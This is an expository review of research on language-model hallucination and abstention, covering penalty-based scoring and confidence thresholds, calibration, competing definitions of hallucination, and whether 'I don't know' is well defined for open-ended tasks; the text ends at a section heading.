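# When saying "I don't know" makes sense in open-ended generation

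## What "I don't know" means when a question has one answer

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by predicting one word or word fragment after another. This produces text that usually reads well whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a claim in that text that is false by the task's standard of truth. Other definitions exist, but this one works for questions of fact. One way to reduce hallucinations is abstention, where the model declines to answer or leaves out part of an answer. The plainest form of abstention is saying "I don't know".

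A user might ask a language model for someone's birthday or for a short story about a lighthouse keeper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the first kind of request, in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked for the birthday of OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

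The theory of abstention is simplest for questions like the birthday, where one date is right and every other date is wrong. The model got the date wrong, and "I don't know" would have been honest. The lighthouse story has no single right version, so it is unclear what a wrong one would look like, or what the model would be admitting if it said it didn't know.

### Right, wrong or silent

A response to a question with one answer can be right, wrong or an abstention. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a standard test from OpenAI that uses this division and contains 4,326 short factual questions. Each question had to have exactly one answer. The question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so they had to ask which city or which company.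 A second person then answered each question independently, and the team kept it only if the two answers matched.

A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged, meaning that the claim is made but marked as uncertain. One sample question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect.

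The Obama question also shows the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and better information could reduce it. Uncertainty about Kalai's birthday is purely epistemic, since his passport would settle it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with full knowledge, for example because several answers are right. Someone who knows everything about how the Obamas met could still say either "Chicago" or "a law firm". Wei and colleagues removed most aleatoric uncertainty from SimpleQA by requiring each question to have a single answer, so a model's uncertainty about one of these questions nearly always comes from missing knowledge.

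### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the consequence with a question about someone's birthday, where a blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and an abstention has none.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) proves the general version. Suppose every response scores 1 or 0, abstentions always score 0, and at least one of a finite list of responses would score 1. Even if the test-taker has no idea which, the chances that each response would score 1 must add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a chance above zero. Giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining.

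Penalizing wrong answers can change which model looks better. The same team ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. Its accuracy was nearly five points higher, but it made more than three and a half times as many errors. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. Few tests deduct anything. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench, which grades replies to real user chats, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with hallucinations in it.

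### The threshold rule

The remedy is to charge for errors. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and take off a penalty of L points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The number t is the confidence threshold. The table shows the expected score from answering at three levels of knowledge, for each of the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues use in their Nature paper.

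| Penalty L | Threshold t | 80% likely to be right | 60% likely to be right | Blind birthday guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.003 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −8.97 |

The top row is plain accuracy, where every guess pays. At L = 1 the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. At L = 3 one error wipes out three right answers, and at L = 9 it wipes out nine. (Anyone checking against the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues will find a penalty of 2 next to t = 0.75. That is a slip; the formula gives 3.)

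The rule takes several forms, all of which lead to the same decision at the same value of p. The Nature experiment gives t points for an abstention and none for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t for a right answer and deducts t for a wrong one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case. Some national exams, including India's JEE, have also long deducted marks for wrong answers.

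Selective prediction means answering some questions and declining others. Its two measures are coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. On the SimpleQA figures above, GPT-5-mini had a coverage of 37% and a risk of 57%, while o4-mini had a coverage of 97% and a risk of 79%. Either number alone can mislead, since a system that correctly answers one easy question and declines the rest has zero risk. Moon combines the two using the threshold t. On the scale where abstaining earns t, a system's gain over never answering is coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t). At L = 1 this gain is negative for GPT-5-mini, so it would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

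### Where the probability comes from

All of this requires an estimate of p. The usual requirement for such an estimate is calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if weather forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Wei and colleagues tested models' calibration in two ways. First, they asked models for a percentage confidence along with each answer. Higher percentages went with more right answers, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Second, they asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence. For OpenAI's o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched its accuracy.

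To decide when to abstain, a model needs an uncertainty score that separates its wrong answers from its right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to hold back. The standard measure of separation is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it attaches 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one.

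A model's ordinary wording is a poor measure of whether its answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models added unprompted hedges to 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The hedges therefore carry some information, but their AUROC was only 0.56. A reader who relied on hedges to spot errors would miss about three quarters of them.

### Telling the model the score

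A penalty that only the grader knows about cannot guide the model's choice. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the prompt, next to the question. In the Nature article, they tested how this changes the case for a simple method of reducing hallucinations. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

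They ran this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026 with four leading models of the time. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score at L = 1, rule unstated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
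| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check helps in every case when the rule is stated, but otherwise it lowers every model's accuracy. A developer who tracks accuracy without stating the rule would therefore discard the check.

Gemini's accuracy falls to 0.61 in one column and rises to 0.73 in the next because the two columns use different checks. Abstaining is pointless when the prompt states that errors carry no penalty, so for that condition the researchers used a check that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. The rise to 0.73 comes from that choice, since abstaining cannot raise accuracy. The second sample is therefore useful in both settings, once the prompt specifies which one applies. The two right-hand columns also show that a penalty favours the check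 even when the model isn't told about it. When the rubric is open, accuracy no longer counts against the check. The instruction to guess alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check because they answered questions they should have declined, even though they were told the penalty.

Studies disagree about whether models abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. Kalai and colleagues found that their four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 on harder science questions and school mathematics, and saw almost no change in how often models abstained. They then applied the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence themselves,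 instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, this raised the scores of all ten models they list at high penalties, but all ten stayed below zero because their stated confidence was far too high.

Moon shows that a rise in abstention can easily be mistaken for caution. In 12 versions of small open models, at a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. The models were reacting to the wording, since raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point with the line in place and slightly reduced it without the line. These models are far smaller than the ones in the Nature experiment, so the result may not apply to those, but changing the stated penalty for a wrong answer and checking whether the decisions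 change is a good test for any system.

### What the threshold rule takes for granted

The rule rests on four assumptions, and even trivia questions meet them only roughly.

The question must have one answer that somebody can grade. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is still faulty after filtering. For instance, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year has two right answers. For longer outputs such as a biography, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting the whole response as an error if it contains any falsehood.

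There must also be a probability that the answer is right, and the model needs a usable estimate of it. A penalty gives the model an incentive to use such an estimate but doesn't provide one. Estimates also transfer poorly between sets of questions. Moon adjusted models' self-assessments to match their accuracy on one set of trivia questions, then applied a 0.75 threshold to another set. The models did worse than they would have by never answering.

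Someone must know how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues concede in Nature that this depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They propose stating a value of L and grading against it, which makes a test fair but doesn't make that value right for any particular user. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a public ranking of current models, the net score is zero when a model gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers. That amounts to L = 1, or a threshold of 50%, which few people would consider high enough for a pharmacist's answers.

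Finally, a grader must be able to recognise an abstention. Under the stated rule, Moon's main grader, a language model, counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, and more than a third of those did not declare it in their first sentence. A simpler grader that looked only for that declaration would have missed them. Partial answers are even harder to classify. If DeepSeek-V3 had replied "sometime in autumn" when asked for Kalai's birthday, SimpleQA's definitions would group the reply with abstentions, because it neither gives the date nor contradicts it. The reply would have scored zero, the same as "I don't know", even though it rules out three quarters of the year.

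## Stating what a response can be wrong about

A grader can check a birthday against one document, but a longer response often has no single standard to check it against. A summary of a news article, for instance, can contradict the article, the real world or its own earlier sentences, and a statement that matches the article can still be false about the real world. A grader therefore has to name the standard of truth before calling anything a hallucination. Researchers have often skipped this step, so "hallucination" now has several incompatible meanings.

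### How the meaning changed

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where hallucination was once a goal. A program that sharpens low-resolution images has to fill in detail that the camera never recorded.

"Hallucination" became a criticism in machine translation. In 2018 Katherine Lee and colleagues used it for translations that go badly wrong after a tiny change to the input, such as a misspelling or a different capital letter, as *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) recounts. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, also studied failures that occur without such a change, including "detached" translations that are unrelated to the source sentence. Translations were judged against the source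 text rather than the world, since a good translation of a false sentence is also false.

Researchers working on summarization still judged outputs against the source, but phrase by phrase. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted any phrase that the document doesn't support as a hallucination. They called it intrinsic if it misused material from the document and extrinsic if it added material from elsewhere. One of their BBC articles was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the date was an extrinsic hallucination because the article gave no year.

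Cases like this led Maynez and colleagues to separate faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. They accepted true background knowledge in a summary, but over 90% of the additions they found (extrinsic hallucinations) were wrong.

Ji and colleagues kept the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their definitions. In their survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Some errors therefore change class. For example, another summary of the Goldsmith article called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues classed that as intrinsic because it garbled names and titles from the article. But the article doesn't contradict it, so it is extrinsic under the newer definitions.

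Chatbot users usually ask questions without attaching a source document, and as chatbots spread, many researchers began to use "hallucination" for any fluent but false statement about the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) objects to this usage. It reserves the word for output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the model's training data, and treats factuality as a separate problem. Under this definition, if a model's training data ends before the latest Summer Olympics and it names the previous host city as the most recent one, its answer is outdated but not a hallucination.

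That distinction is useful to a developer, because the two faults need different remedies, but it is much less useful to someone judging a response, who normally can't inspect the training data. Even Bang and colleagues had to assume that the training data included Wikipedia. They also use "extrinsic" in a third sense, to mean inconsistent with the training data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports a fourth, in which intrinsic causes lie in the model and extrinsic causes involve its knowledge. A reported rate of "extrinsic hallucination" is hard to interpret without knowing which sense the researchers used.

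Some recent definitions are broader still. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, include output that reads well but is incorrect, weakly grounded, incoherent or misleading. They chose a broad definition because they were designing a questionnaire about how reliable chatbots seem to their users. The 193 people who tried it rated chatbots lower on verifiable sources and non-deceptive presentation than on factual accuracy. So users mind faults other than falsehood, but a single count of all these faults can't show which one a system has.

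### Errors that the definitions run together

*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) shows that the definitions cause problems even in a task much simpler than chat. A program has to write a sentence from three facts about a place: it is a restaurant, it serves Italian food, and its prices are low. Under a definition by Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner, the sentence contains a hallucination if it doesn't follow from the facts, and it omits something if the facts don't follow from it. The table compares the results of applying this definition, Ji and colleagues' definition, and van Deemter's own scheme to four sentences.

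| The place is … | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | van Deemter |
|---|---|---|---|
| an Italian restaurant | omission | not covered | too weak |
| an affordable veggie Italian restaurant | hallucination | extrinsic | too strong |
| a veggie restaurant | hallucination and omission | extrinsic | independent of the facts |
| an affordable Norwegian restaurant | hallucination and omission | intrinsic | contradicts the facts |

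Dušek and Kasner give the same label to the sentences about the veggie restaurant and the Norwegian one, although only the Norwegian one conflicts with the facts. Ji and colleagues give the same label to both sentences about veggie restaurants, although one keeps all the facts and the other omits the cuisine and the price. Van Deemter distinguishes all four sentences by asking whether the sentence follows from the facts, whether the facts follow from the sentence and, if neither holds, whether they contradict each other.

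Van Deemter doesn't think logic can settle every case. If the data gives a temperature above 22°C, it is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows. A strictly literal reader would object to "wall-to-wall sunshine" because the weather data includes nothing about walls. In a pilot study of advertisements, van Deemter's team encouraged annotators to accept claims like "This place has an amazing atmosphere" because they would be hard to prove false in court. As he points out, annotators are then judging whether the sentence is true, or likely to be, instead of whether it follows from the input.

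An open-ended task, such as writing an essay or a free-form answer, has no list of input facts to express, so the grader must instead ask whether the text is true and whether it is informative enough for its purpose. Van Deemter calls it optimistic to think that anyone can always answer those questions objectively, and gives a political essay as an example.

A text can also mislead without containing a false sentence. If a weather forecast leaves out a hurricane, people will conclude that there won't be one. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives a similar example from a computer-written basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would call any statement that misleads readers a hallucination, even if it is literally true.

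Taken literally, that rule makes the verdict depend on the reader. It is easier to write down what the sentence implies and judge that as a separate claim. For example, the implied claim "Thomas played for the Grizzlies" is false. This doesn't help with the hurricane example, where there is no sentence to start from, so a grader has to look for omissions separately.

The label "hallucination" also doesn't measure how harmful an error is. Reiter observes that if a doctor's notes wrongly record that the patient was vomiting, the mistake is serious, but the same mistake about the patient's wife probably isn't. So a system that hallucinates more can be better if fewer of its hallucinations are dangerous.

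### Naming the reference world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, which they revised in June 2026, don't pick one standard of truth. They require the grader to state it. Their definition has four parts:

- The reference world is whatever decides what is true in the task. It could be a document, a database, a chess position or the real world.
- The view is the part of the reference world that the model can see when it responds.
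- The conflict policy settles which source wins when sources disagree.
- The truth function labels each claim true, false or unknown, given the reference world and the conflict policy.

For an input x and a claim c, the truth function T(x, c) returns one of those three labels. A response contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one of its claims.

Their opening example shows why the reference world must be specified before a response is judged. A prompt contains the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, which gives an address, but it is correct if the reference is the real world.

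If the model replies "221B Baker Street", the verdicts are reversed, because the answer is true according to the passage but false of the real London, where no such detective lived. A pupil doing a reading exercise needs the address, while a tourist hoping to meet Holmes needs to be told that he is fictional. If the grader uses both the passage and general knowledge, the conflict policy must specify which takes precedence.

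The view affects what information a model has, but not what is true. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that has no access to documents and names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The winner was Jon Fosse, so the reply is a hallucination even though the model had no record to consult. Giving the model a search engine would change the view but not the correct answer. The same four parts also apply to a summary of a company's earnings, a question about the invented country of Freedonia, and a web-browsing agent that tries to click a button that isn't on the page.

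### When the reference is silent

The label "unknown" matters in this definition because Liu and colleagues don't count an unknown claim as a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues did count phrases that the document merely failed to support. Choosing one rule over the other can greatly change a set of results.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares human and language-model labels for 900 answers to factual questions from three small open models. A human annotator marked an answer as a hallucination if it contained a specific falsehood or contradicted the reference answer, and 401 answers met that rule. Language models then judged the same answers against short reference answers under two instructions. One instruction asked for faithfulness to the reference. The other matched the human rule by counting only contradictions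 and false specifics.

GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the 499 good answers under the faithfulness instruction, but only 76 under the correctness instruction. With the correctness instruction, the judge missed 47 of the 401 hallucinations instead of 4, but its total errors fell from 385 to 123.

The good answers wrongly flagged under the faithfulness instruction were typically right answers with a true detail added. If the reference is just "Wout Weghorst", then "Wout Weghorst, a striker" goes beyond it. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such additions, the share of good answers flagged under this instruction fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the instruction more leniently and wrongly flagged only 84 good answers. If a grader leaves the rule vague, the standard therefore depends on the judging model. Faithfulness can still be a good standard. It may be what the user wants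 from a summary, and then an unsupported addition is a fault even if it is true.

### What the definition leaves open

Liu and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't specify how to divide a response into claims, and that the choice of conflict policy may be subjective when reputable sources disagree.

It also doesn't cover most hedged claims, such as "X is likely true", because it is unclear what would make them false. It would cover "X is 70% likely to be true", since that gives a number. But one outcome can't refute a 70% estimate. Only the outcomes of many such estimates can show that they are off, which is what calibration measures. So a grader needs to record separately whether the claim is true and how confidently the model made it.

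No complete reference exists for the whole world, and this is the limit that matters most for open-ended work. Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded and dated substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. This makes grading possible, but the grader then measures agreement with the snapshot, which can be out of date or wrong. A grader using Wikipedia would also label a true claim as unknown if its subject is too obscure to be covered there.

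Liu and colleagues' formula for hallucination is also broader than the meaning they intend. They want to reserve the term for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world, and they exclude cases where a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound sure. The formula covers any false claim, so DeepSeek-V3's three wrong guesses at Kalai's birthday count as hallucinations whatever caused them. The formula is the better guide for judging outputs, because a reader can check a date but can't see why the model produced it.

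### What researchers have measured

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) audited all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% counted any factual error as a hallucination, 35% counted only confident factual errors, 21% counted departures from a source, and 4% counted contradictions within a response. About three quarters therefore used the facts as their standard, but they disagreed about whether to count an error that the model had hedged.

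Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 said that hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The sample is small, and researchers who answer a survey about definitions may care about them more than most, but the gap between what they recommend and what they report doing is still wide.

Kim's team agrees with the 35%. They count only confident falsehoods as hallucinations, because expressed doubt warns the reader to check the reply. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes the same definition. The argument about risk is sound, but the definition exempts too much. The team's category of expressed uncertainty includes both "I don't know" and "I am not sure but maybe 15 June", even though the second gives a wrong date. It is simpler to call a false claim a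 hallucination whether or not the model hedged it, and to record the hedge as well.

Their labels also describe questions more than replies. They put each question to a model in many wordings and under several instructions. If the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once, the question went into the uncertainty category, even if the original reply was a confident falsehood. In tests on two small open models, adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" raised that category from 2% to 32% of the questions it had got wrong, and cut persistent confident errors from 36% to 4%. This is good evidence that the models would often express uncertainty if prompted to, but a user who doesn't include such an instruction can still get a confident falsehood.

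### Sorting one response sentence by sentence

Suppose a parent pastes in a leaflet from a lighthouse museum and asks for advice about visiting on Saturday with children aged four and seven, and for the opening of a bedtime story about Mara, a lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the dark. According to the leaflet, the museum opens at ten, the tower has 112 steps, children must be at least five to climb it, and the station is three kilometres away. The model's response has eight sentences.

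| Sentence | Kind | What could make it false | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. According to the leaflet, the museum opens at ten on Saturdays. | Claim about a source | The leaflet | True |
| 2. The tower has 121 steps. | Claim about the world | The tower, with the leaflet as evidence | False, if the leaflet is right |
| 3. Many lighthouses use Fresnel lenses, the invention of a German physicist. | Claim about the world | The historical record | False: Fresnel was French |
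| 4. The station is close by. | Vague claim about the world | The distance, given a cut-off for "close" | Unclear |
| 5. The view from the top is gorgeous. | Matter of taste | Nothing | Can only be poor |
| 6. Take both children up the tower before lunch. | Recommendation | Nothing, taken literally | Poor |
| 7. Mara had kept the light for thirty years. | Claim about a fiction | The facts of the story so far | Nothing contradicts it |
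| 8. In all that time she had never been afraid of the dark. | Claim about a fiction | The parent's description of Mara | False |

Sentence 1 is only about the leaflet, so it stays true even if the museum has changed its hours since printing it. Sentence 2 is about the museum itself, so its truth doesn't depend on what the leaflet says. If the parent counts 121 steps on the way up, the response was right and the leaflet was wrong, but a grader who treats the leaflet as final would still mark the sentence false. That may be reasonable for grading a summary, but the parent cares about the actual museum.

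The leaflet contains nothing about Fresnel, so someone checking sentence 3 only for faithfulness would call it unsupported, while someone checking facts would call it false.

Sentence 4 resembles Reiter's example of a tourist attraction described as close when it is 10 km away. Three kilometres is close by car but far on foot with a four-year-old. At some distance "close" becomes plainly false, but nobody can say exactly where. The model could have avoided the problem by giving the distance.

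No fact about the lighthouse can make sentence 5 false. The sentence can still be poor, for instance if the parent asked only about practical matters. "I loved the view when I visited" would be false, because it reports a visit that never happened.

Sentence 6 is an instruction, so it can't be true or false, but it is bad advice. It also implies that both children may climb the tower, which the leaflet contradicts. Writing out that implied claim lets a grader catch the most consequential error in the response, a hallucination that checking only literal assertions would miss.

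Mara doesn't exist, so the real world can't make sentences 7 and 8 false. Nothing about her career was settled before sentence 7, which settles it. If the story later put her in her second year as a keeper, that would be false by the story's own facts. Sentence 8 contradicts what the parent had already specified. A grader could also accurately call this a failure to follow the request.

The response also leaves out the age limit, a fault that no row of the table can show. The parent needed to know the limit before promising a four-year-old a trip up the tower.

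## Whether abstention is well defined for open-ended tasks

The lighthouse response would have been better without its wrong step count and its claim that Fresnel was German. Leaving out those two sentences is a kind of abstention, but the threshold rule doesn't describe it, because that rule compares one probability with one number and the model then either answers or stays silent. A sceptic could conclude that abstention has a clear meaning only for questions like the one about Kalai's birthday.

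Part of this case comes from the limitations that Kalai and colleagues list in their 2025 preprint. Their framework handles open-ended prompts only roughly, and it leaves out hidden context, the size of an error and most ways to signal uncertainty. They don't conclude that abstention is meaningless for open-ended tasks. That conclusion and two of the arguments for it (that there is no probability of being right, and that some outputs assert nothing) are reconstructions of what a sceptic could say.

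### No probability of being right

The threshold rule needs p, the chance that the answer is right. If someone asks a model to describe a lighthouse, thousands of different replies would be acceptable, and no single one is the right answer. The sceptic can say that p doesn't exist here, so there is nothing to compare with the threshold.

The chance of being right, p, is still defined when a prompt has many right answers. In the preprint's mathematics, each prompt has a set of valid responses, which can be any size, and a set of errors, and p is the chance that the response belongs to the valid set. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) makes a related objection to an earlier proof that assumed one correct answer per input. Many wordings can express the same meaning, so a response that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. Xu adds that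 "I don't know" shouldn't simply count as a wrong answer.

The sceptic has a better version of the argument. Many open-ended replies are neither valid nor invalid, only better or worse. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, handle graded quality by replacing the probability with an expected score. Let S(y′, y) be the value of giving reply y′ if y were a correct reply. The model doesn't know y, but it can generate samples of what y might be and take the average:

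expected score of y′ = average of S(y′, y) over the sampled y.

If S is 1 when two replies match and 0 when they don't, this average is the estimated probability of being right, so a question with one answer is a special case. Now suppose S can take any value from 0 to 1, and a candidate reply scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 against four samples. Its expected score is 0.7, so the model should answer if "I don't know" is worth 0.5 to the user and abstain if it is worth 0.8. Comparing the expected score with the value of abstaining is a small extension of the method. Wang and Holmes use a related measure to decide which prompts deserve extra worked examples before the model answers.

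Calibration can also be defined for open-ended tasks, without sorting replies into right and wrong. A model is calibrated in this sense if replies with an expected score of 0.7 earn 0.7 on average when someone grades them.

Someone has to choose S, though, and a poor choice gives misleading results. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is certain of an answer and can support it with many different facts. Its replies cite different facts, so few of them logically imply one another. If S checks whether two replies have the same meaning, this model looks as uncertain as one that is guessing. Fiction is harder still, because two good stories about Mara may have almost nothing in common, so a story's similarity to a hypothetical correct story means very little. The method also relies on the model's own samples, so if the model repeats the same mistake in all of them, its expected score will be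 high.

### Open prompts that nobody could answer

Some decisions to abstain hardly need a probability. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, give three grounds for declining to answer:

- **The query:** it is ambiguous, lacks necessary information or asks for something that nobody could know.
- **The model:** it isn't confident enough that its answer is correct.
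- **Human values:** answering could compromise safety, privacy or fairness, or the user is asking the model for personal opinions.

None of these grounds for abstaining applies only to questions with one answer. For example, a parent who asks for advice about "the museum" without naming it hasn't given enough information for anyone to advise them. The third ground doesn't depend on ignorance. A model that declines to give out a private address may know the address, in which case "I don't know" would be a lie.

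*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models with faulty queries. Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real names into 62,411 names of things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", "Battle for Wagner" and "Delta Air train crash". They kept a name only if it never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models questions such as what the name meant or where the event took place.

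A request to explain entermolecule chemistry is open-ended, since it has no reference answer and an explanation could take any form. But entermolecule chemistry doesn't exist, so any information a model gives about it is a hallucination. Abstaining is clearly right, and a grader can see this without a list of valid responses.

When Jung and Gonen asked six small open models what an invented name meant, the models supplied information 33.4% of the time. They did so only 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed. The models could often tell that a name was invented, but they were less likely to object when the question assumed it was real. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much more capable model, showed a wider gap on invented terms, supplying information on 41.6% of questions about meaning and 6.3% of questions about existence.

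Models also fabricated more when asked about a term's uses or its closest relatives than when asked about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest that looser questions allow a wider range of plausible answers. If they are right, open-endedness makes models worse at abstaining when they should still abstain.

The test is limited because absence from a collection of documents doesn't prove that something doesn't exist. A web search suggested that 4.6% of the names Jung and Gonen checked were real, but leaving those out didn't change their findings. They also observed that chatbots with web search often abstain, probably because the search finds nothing.

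The results refute the claim that abstention never has a clear meaning for open-ended prompts, but they don't settle ordinary cases. Every claim about entermolecule chemistry is false, whereas a request for a biography usually involves some facts that the model knows and some that it doesn't. Declining everything unfamiliar would be a poor policy, because a model can sometimes work out an answer it was never given. In Xu's example, a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

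Jung and Gonen also read 64 of the abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained hallucinated information. In one, Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-known Delta Air train crash, then reported that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. The benchmark counts a reply like this as a success because its judge only decides whether the response as a whole abstains.

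### One falsehood in fifty claims

Kalai and colleagues' rule that one falsehood makes a whole response an error would count many long responses as errors even when almost all of their claims are true. Suppose a biography makes 50 independent claims, each 98% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Even if an error loses only one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, so it should refuse to write the biography. Each claim would have to be at least 98.7% likely to be true for the chance of a flawless text to exceed 50%, and 99.8% likely for it to exceed 90%.

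The 36% figure depends on the claims being independent, and in real text they often aren't. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims wrong at once. Errors then cluster in a few bad biographies, and more of the others have no false claims, even though the average is still one per biography.

The natural reply is to count errors rather than check only whether there are any. Kalai and colleagues suggest this when they propose considering degrees of hallucination for open-ended prompts. A grader could give one point for each true claim and deduct L points for each false one, so the expected score for the biography would be 50 × (0.98 − 0.02L). The table compares this score with the expected score when the whole biography is graded as a single answer. Abstaining scores zero in both cases.

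| Penalty L | Whole biography as one answer | Each claim scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.27 | +48 |
| 3 | −1.54 | +46 |
| 9 | −5.36 | +40 |

If each claim is scored separately, the biography is worth writing unless a false claim does at least 49 times as much harm as a true one does good.

An all-or-nothing rule still suits outputs whose parts are useless without each other. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, accepts a fix only if it passes the software's own tests. One invalid step can also ruin a proof. In a biography, by contrast, the birthplace is still useful even if the wedding date is wrong.

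### Abstention in degrees

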